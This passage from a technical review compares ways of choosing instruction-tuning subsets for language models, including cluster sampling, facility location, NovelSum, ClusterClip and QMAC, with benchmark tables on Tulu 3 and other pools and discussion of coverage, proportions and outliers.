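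They also tried taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one. This covered the clusters equally well, so it should have matched random sampling if poor coverage were the only problem with choosing difficult examples. In their early experiments, it was consistently worse. The difficult examples themselves may therefore be less useful for training, perhaps because some have wrong answers or unusual wording.

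The more demanding test used 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, a pool covering many domains. The table shows OLMo 2 7B's scores. A HumanEval problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts is correct.

| Test | Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Random | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | One per cluster | 61.6 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 62.1 | 62.6 | |
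| MMLU | Variability | 61.6 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 61.9 | |
| BBH | Random | 47.4 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
| BBH | One per cluster | 48.6 | 48.8 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 48.4 | |
| BBH | Variability | 7.5 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 47.9 | |
| HumanEval | Random | 30.8 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| HumanEval | One per cluster | 30.5 | 31.8 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | |
| HumanEval | Variability | 14.9 | 31.5 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 30.6 | |

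Drawing one example per cluster beat random sampling in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three, with an average gain of 0.7 points. On MMLU, cluster sampling won at every budget, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. On HumanEval, it was 4.7 points worse at the 5% budget and about three points better at the larger budgets. The HumanEval scores are noisy. Random sampling's score fell by more than five points between the 5% and 10% budgets and then recovered.

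The results for variability don't fit the coverage explanation well. Variability beat random sampling on MMLU at four of the five budgets, and on BBH at 5% and 10%. If its subsets cover Tulu 3 as poorly as they covered the question-answering datasets, coverage can't be the main influence on those scores. Its BBH score rose from 7.5 at the smallest budget to 49.7 at the next, so the low score looks more like a failure to answer in the expected format than a lack of reasoning ability.

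An experiment by Cui and colleagues gives coverage somewhat stronger support. They chose 50,000 examples from Tulu 3 using their coverage objective alone, without quality scores or length limits. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 45.1 after training on this subset, compared with 43.3 for a uniform random subset. The two scores come from slightly different training set-ups. The full H-MSAE method scored 0.5 points higher in the set-up used for the coverage subset, so the gain from coverage may be closer to 1.3 points.

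### Matching proportions and spreading evenly

Drawing one example per cluster does not preserve the pool's proportions, because a large cluster supplies no more examples than a small one.

The difference is smaller than it seems because k-means places more clusters where the data are dense. Krishna, Mak and Joseph (2019), in *Distributional Clustering*, explain how far this goes. If the data have density f in d dimensions, then with very many clusters the density of the centres becomes proportional to

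f^(d/(d + 2))

In one dimension, a region 100 times as dense as another gets only 4.6 times as many centres for its size. In 4,096 dimensions, it would get 99.8 times as many, almost in proportion to its density.

Embeddings have thousands of entries, but nearby embeddings usually vary in far fewer directions. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) estimates about 11 dimensions for OpenHermes, a text instruction dataset. If this local dimension determines how centres are distributed, the denser region would get about 49 times as many centres. Choosing one example per cluster would then loosely follow the pool's proportions, but would over-represent sparse regions by a factor of about two relative to the dense one.

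The two aims differ much more when the pool contains near-copies. Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains 1,000 copies of one example, and the budget is 10%. A subset that matches the pool includes about 100 of the copies. Drawing one example per cluster includes only one, because they all fall into the same cluster. Adding a second copy would also not increase the facility-location objective.

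On Tulu 3, a random 5% subset has 2,500 examples, and a group that makes up a tenth of the pool usually supplies between 235 and 265 of them. Correcting such a small deviation from the expected 250 seems unlikely to raise MMLU by 1.4 points. If that gain is real, it more likely comes from leaving out redundant examples or including more rare ones.

Arabelly and colleagues take the same number of prompts from each labelled task where possible. In another version, they take at least five prompts from each task and more from tasks on which the model is less confident. They report that this version matched or beat the best existing methods, including facility location, and was simpler to run.

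Giving every cluster an equal share can also hurt, because small clusters are repeated many times. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering*, sorted Open Orca into 2,000 clusters and trained Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, on 5 billion tokens. An equal share is 2.5 million tokens per cluster, so the model would train on a cluster of 10,000 tokens 250 times. To prevent overfitting, their method, ClusterClip, stops using a cluster after five repetitions.

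| Sampling | SuperGLUE | GSM8K | OpenBookQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.1 | 61.5 | 79.8 | 6.60 |
| Equal shares | 63.0 | 58.8 | 78.2 | 6.75 |
| Equal shares, at most five repetitions | 64.3 | 58.7 | 81.4 | 6.90 |

Limiting repetition helped on three of the four tests, but both balanced versions scored almost three points below random sampling on GSM8K. Training more on rare clusters means training less on common ones, some of which may have been useful for mathematics.

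### Which diversity measures predict performance?

Yang and colleagues tested 11 existing diversity measures on the subsets of 10,000 conversations described earlier, with 53 subsets for Llama 3 8B and 25 for Qwen2.5 7B. For each measure, they averaged two kinds of correlation with the trained models' scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. GPT-4 was the judge for both benchmarks.

| Measure | What a high value means | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
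|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Texts repeat few words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Facility location | Pool examples have a similar chosen example | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Partition entropy | The subset spreads evenly over the pool's clusters | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Chosen examples have no close neighbours in the subset | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Cluster inertia | Chosen examples are far from their cluster centres | 0.83 | 0.76 |
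| NovelSum | Chosen examples are far from their neighbours, with more credit in dense regions | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Facility-location scores tracked performance fairly well with Llama but hardly at all with Qwen. The weak Qwen result may partly reflect an error in the scores. A subset with only 5,000 distinct examples, each included twice, has a score of 3.57 × 10^5. The subset of 10,000 that greedy selection chose to maximise this score has a lower score of 3.54 × 10^5, which would be very surprising if both were calculated the same way.

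The Llama figure, on the other hand, may be too flattering. The 53 subsets include deliberately poor ones, such as 100 examples repeated 100 times each, and almost any diversity measure can identify those. Other subsets come from separate datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, whose responses may also differ in quality. Among the subsets that a developer might seriously consider, the facility-location score was much less informative:

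| Selection, Llama 3 8B | Facility-location score (× 10^5) | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.99 | 6.18 | 75.5 |
| Greedy facility location | 2.99 | 6.21 | 75.9 |
| k-means | 2.99 | 6.33 | 75.5 |
| k-centre | 2.73 | 6.33 | 75.3 |

Random sampling matches greedy facility location to three digits on the objective that greedy selection maximizes. Across the pool of about 396,000 examples, the average similarity to the closest chosen example is about 0.76 for both. The subsets with repeated examples show that much smaller subsets come close, because extra copies add nothing to the score. One distinct example scores 1.25, 100 score 2.52, 1,000 score 2.83 and 5,000 score 2.97. The first 1,000 examples therefore account for 91% of the improvement from one example to 10,000.

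In this pool, then, greedy selection with cosine similarity could barely improve on the coverage of random sampling at a budget of 10,000. The small differences in test scores are consistent with that. The result may not hold for a narrow RBF kernel, which gives less weight to moderate similarity.

Other measures of breadth show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues calculated partition entropy over 1,000 clusters, for which the maximum is 9.97. The random subset scored 9.80 and the k-means subset 9.87. Cui and colleagues measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a subset's embeddings spread, for subsets of Tulu 3. Random sampling scored 156 and H-MSAE 158. DEITA and MIG scored lower than random sampling, at 150 and 149, although both include a diversity rule.

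NovelSum, the measure that Yang and colleagues propose, had the highest correlations. It adds up the distances from each chosen example to the others, after dividing each distance by its rank from nearest to farthest. It also increases distances to examples in dense regions of the pool, on the grounds that a model can still learn different things from similar mathematics or programming examples.

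NovelSum was designed after its creators saw where the other measures failed on the Llama subsets, so its correlation of 0.97 isn't an independent test. The correlation also depends on the settings. Ignoring the ranks lowers it to 0.55, and doubling the adjustment for density lowers it to 0.76. The correlation of 0.90 for Qwen is better evidence. Choosing the data with NovelSum raised Llama's scores to 6.47 on MT-Bench and 78.1 on AlpacaEval, above every method in the table.

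### Matching the whole distribution

QMAC, the method in *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds*, treats similarity to the pool's distribution as the goal. It compares the pool and the subset through their characteristic functions, averages of waves over the embeddings:

φ(t) = average over x of exp(i t · x)

Here i is the square root of −1, and t sets the direction and frequency of the wave. Low frequencies capture broad structure, such as the mix of tasks, and high frequencies capture local detail. The mismatch is the average of |φ_subset(t) − φ_pool(t)|² over many random values of t. If the difference is zero at every t, the two distributions are identical.

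Unlike facility location, this objective favors subsets in which common examples remain common. A random subset already does well on it. With k examples, the expected mismatch at each frequency is at most 1/k, so for 10,000 examples it is at most 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 4. QMAC is designed to reduce the mismatch further while also raising the average quality score assigned by another language model.

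QMAC beat random sampling on text instructions, text reasoning, and reasoning about images, the three kinds of data where the paper compared only those two methods. The text instructions were 100,000 examples from OpenHermes, and the budgets were 10% to 30%. But quality may explain most of that gain. At the 30% budget, the quality term had a weight of 83, compared with 1 for the mismatch, so a subset with an average quality 1.2% above random could have twice the mismatch of a random subset and score just as well.

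The paper tests quality and matching separately only on Vision-Flan, a set of instructions about images, using a LLaVA model from 2023. Quality alone did better than matching alone at a budget of 5%, and matching alone did better at larger budgets. Combining the two was best at every budget. The paper does not test whether matching alone helps with text instructions.

### When spreading out selects noise

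Methods that favour rare examples also tend to favour errors. A corrupted text and the only good example of an unusual skill can both be far from everything else, and the embeddings don't show which is worth keeping. Cui and colleagues likewise warn that noisy examples can produce large gains in coverage.

Unlike k-centre, facility location resists outliers at small budgets, when each chosen example represents many others. But with a budget of 20%, each represents only about five. Raising the similarity of those five by 0.05 each adds 0.25 to the score, while an outlier can raise the score by up to about 1 by representing itself, so greedy selection would prefer the outlier. It could take nearly every outlier in the pool, five times as many as random sampling would.

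This doesn't always visibly hurt results. In Bhatt and colleagues' test, facility location beat random sampling at the two larger budgets, so the outliers in that pool were probably few, harmless or useful.

One precaution is to clean the pool first. Yang and colleagues found that short texts were often of low quality and could act as outliers, so they removed everything under 256 tokens, along with most non-English text. This reduced the pool from about 506,000 examples to 396,000. But a length rule also discards good short answers that a developer may want the model to learn from.

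Quality scores are another precaution. In Cui and colleagues' tests on Qwen3 1.7B, removing the quality weights from H-MSAE lowered its average score from 46.8 to 45.4. But the scoring model gives short examples higher scores, so they also had to control the mix of lengths.

Some unusual examples are still worth choosing. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ways of choosing examples within each cluster. Examples near the edge consistently gave better results than random ones or those near the centre. An example at the edge of a cluster still has neighbours that resemble it, so it is less likely to be an error than one far from every cluster.
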